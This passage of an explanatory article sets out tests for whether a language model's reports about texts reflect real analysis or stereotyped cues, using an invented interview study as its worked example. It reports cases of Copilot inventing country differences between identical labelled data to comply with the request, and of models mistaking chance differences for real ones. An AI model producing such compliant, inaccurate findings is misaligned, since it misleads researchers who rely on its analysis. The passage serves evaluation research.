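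Some of these questions may have been unanswerable, since nobody had checked that the sentences contained evidence for all 195 features. On the 22 features chosen because sentences can reveal them, the models beat the baseline in plain text for the 15 unidentified languages in Latin script, but only by about two points. Low scores here may therefore partly reflect missing evidence in the sentences.

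Models do better when the text already contains the analysis. Yang, Hammerly and colleagues (*LLM Agents as Computational Typologists*, 2026) built an agent that searches reference grammars, the books in which linguists describe a language, and tested it on 25 grammars. The books' explanations improved its coding of Grambank features much more than their example sentences did, even though linguists had labelled the parts of every word in the examples. Adding the examples to the explanations made no significant difference. An explanation may state the answer outright, so the agent only has to find and interpret it, while the examples require the kind of induction that the models in the other study failed at.

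### The same tests for other features

Most of these conditions have counterparts for features other than grammar. The table shows what to expect from each test if the report comes from a fixed prior, a cue or analysis of the text.

| Test | Fixed prior | Cue | Analysis of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the topic and ask for a guess | The guess matches the report | The guess matches the report | The report contains things the guess lacks |
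| Vary how much of the text the model receives | The report never changes | It settles as soon as the topic is clear | It changes when the evidence appears |
| Mask identifying details | No change | The report becomes generic or disappears | Little change |
| Break the structure that carries the evidence | No change | Little change | The report changes, or the model abstains |
| Reverse the evidence | The feature is still reported | The feature is still reported | The report reverses too |
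| Swap labels on identical text | No change | The report follows the label | No change |

No single test separates all three explanations. Reversing the evidence can show that the model responds to the text's content, but if the report stays the same, the cause could be a fixed prior or a cue. Swapping labels can detect a cue but can't distinguish a fixed prior from analysis.

In the invented study, suppose the copywriter gives her occupation in turn 3 and first mentions her fear in turn 14, when she says, "I lie awake thinking the software could do my job." For the first test, the team tells the model only that a copywriter gave an interview about AI at work, and asks what she probably said about losing work. Here, unlike on a null text, the model should guess. If its report on the full transcript contains no more than the guess, the model may have taken nothing from the transcript, or the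 copywriter may be typical. Unusual participants are more informative, just as the 952 questions with unusual answers were. One participant might be sure of keeping her job and afraid only for the translation work she does at weekends. If the model reports "anxiety about being replaced at work" for her, it has missed what she said.

To vary the amount of text, the team has a coder confirm that nothing in turns 1 to 13 shows the fear, then cuts the transcript off after turn 13. If the model still reports the fear, the evidence in turn 14 wasn't necessary. This is better than just trying different lengths, because an early plateau is ambiguous when the evidence appears throughout the text. For example, almost every sentence shows word order, so even a careful linguist might learn little more about it from the 17th pair.

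Masking replaces the copywriter's occupation and employer with neutral words, as the study of famous people did with names. Suppose the original report says she fears for the value of creative work, which she never mentions. If that claim disappears when the team masks her occupation, the occupation was probably the cue.

A cipher wouldn't work on the participant's interview because it preserves grammatical patterns but hides what the words mean, and a fear of losing work depends on that meaning. The nearest equivalent is to replace "AI" and "copywriting" with made-up names for an unfamiliar technology and trade, while keeping everything she says about her worry.

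Before breaking the text's structure, the team has to decide which part of it the evidence depends on. Shuffling the speaking turns would leave "I lie awake thinking the software could do my job" intact. Swapping the speaker labels would give that sentence to the interviewer, and the model should then no longer attribute the fear to the participant. The team also needs a control with similar damage elsewhere, such as swapped labels in a passage about holidays, because a model may do worse on any damaged text.

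To reverse the evidence, the team changes turn 14 to "I sleep well, although the software could do my job" and changes every later remark that shows fear. The new remarks should be no more explicit than the originals. A blunt denial would make the test too easy, because models often defer to a text that flatly contradicts what they remember.

The team also has to reverse the text, not just the question. Yang and colleagues had their agent look for evidence on ten well-known generalisations about language, such as subjects usually coming before objects, and on false versions of them. With both explanations and examples, Qwen3.6-27B found that an average of 5.7 out of ten languages supported a true generalisation and 0.1 contradicted it. For the false versions, it found that 0.03 supported them and 5.3 contradicted them. A model that read the grammars well would produce these results, but a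 model that remembered the generalisations could too, because the grammars hadn't changed.

Suppose the team runs some of these tests on the 46 relevant transcripts in which the model reported the fear, with these invented results.

| Version of the transcript | Reports of the fear |
|---|---|
| Full transcript, second run | 45 |
| Full transcript, occupation and employer masked | 44 |
| Cut off before the first sign of fear | 29 |
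| Cut off, occupation and employer masked | 8 |
| Evidence reversed | 5 |

The model evidently responds to what participants say about their fear. It finds the fear in 44 transcripts without knowing the person's job, and seldom reports it when the participant says the opposite. But it also reports the fear in 29 transcripts before there is any sign of it, a number that falls to 8 when it can't see the occupation and employer. The model therefore uses these details as a cue when the text shows no sign of the fear. The team should expect more false reports about copywriters who never mention the fear than the gardening interviews suggested.

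### Identical text with different labels

In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, Kucharski tried a label swap on Microsoft Copilot. He simulated 2,000 survey responses about emotions, labelled them "UK", and added an identical set labelled "US". When he asked how the countries differed, Copilot described differences in tone, intensity and wording. He then put five country labels on identical copies of 200 statements about careers. Copilot reported that Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts, although its own keyword search had just given the same result for every country.

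Frailey (2026), in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, repeated the experiment with labels such as "country one", and Copilot still found differences. It also gave the five unnamed countries real flags, including those of Canada, Japan and South Africa. Compliance with the request is therefore a better explanation than national stereotypes for the claim that the groups differed, though the differences in Kucharski's version look like stereotypes and may have come from them. Frailey also used milder wording. Kucharski had asked how the countries differed, while Frailey asked Copilot to look for differences, which leaves open that there are none.

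Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the duplicates in both datasets after running code to count them. Frailey then gave it 1,000 different responses with country numbers assigned at random, and it reported "real but moderate" differences. It may have described the sample correctly, because random groups are never exactly alike, but it mistook chance differences for real ones. A permutation test of the labels would have revealed this.

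The invented team can send each copy in a separate conversation so that the model can't spot the duplicates. It chooses transcripts that don't reveal the participant's occupation, and adds "Occupation: nurse" to one copy and "Occupation: accountant" to the other. If the two reports differ more than repeated runs with the same label do, the label caused the difference. Neutral labels such as "Group 1" and "Group 2" can serve as a control.

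A change isn't always an error, though, because a human reader would also use the label to interpret the evidence. "The software reads the scans now" suggests a threat to a radiographer's job but not to a receptionist's. The team should therefore use transcripts in which the evidence means the same thing whatever the person's occupation.

### Reading the source from activations

With an open-weight model, researchers can also look for the source of an answer in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) gave four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters statements that contradicted what they had learned, such as that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan, each with a question about the same fact. The researchers trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to tell from the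 activations whether the model would answer from the statement or from memory. The best accuracy was 87%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 2024 probe is now mainly of historical interest. Because the statement and the model's memory always conflicted, the probe may have learned how a model settles conflicts instead of where an answer comes from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided this by making only one source available at a time. Either the model knew a name and the passage omitted it, or the passage contained a name the model didn't know. Their probes scored up to 0.96 out of 1 on macro-F1, which gives both sources equal weight. Without further training, one of them beat the 2024 probe on the kind of test the older probe was built for, by 0.77 to 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B.

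The wording of the passages may account for some of that success, since classifiers given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68. When the right answer appeared in an unrelated passage, the score of a simple probe fell to 0.72 and that of a more complex one to 0.54, which is close to guessing. Brink and colleagues add that each model needs its own probe, and that the method works poorly when an answer has no clear name or other entity. For example, a report that someone is anxious about her job usually contains no such entity.

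*Context or Knowledge* examines what determines a model's statement about where its answer came from. In the main experiment, four models answered a question, and the researchers then removed or replaced the document before asking for the answer's source. The models never changed their statements. The researchers also took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the model's stored internal state for the question and answer from one run to the other. The statement then always matched the run that the state came from. A model's statement therefore depends on something it computed while answering, not on rereading the document.

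That doesn't make the statement reliable, because the stored state may record only that the document contained the answer, not that the model used it. The experiments couldn't distinguish between these two possibilities.
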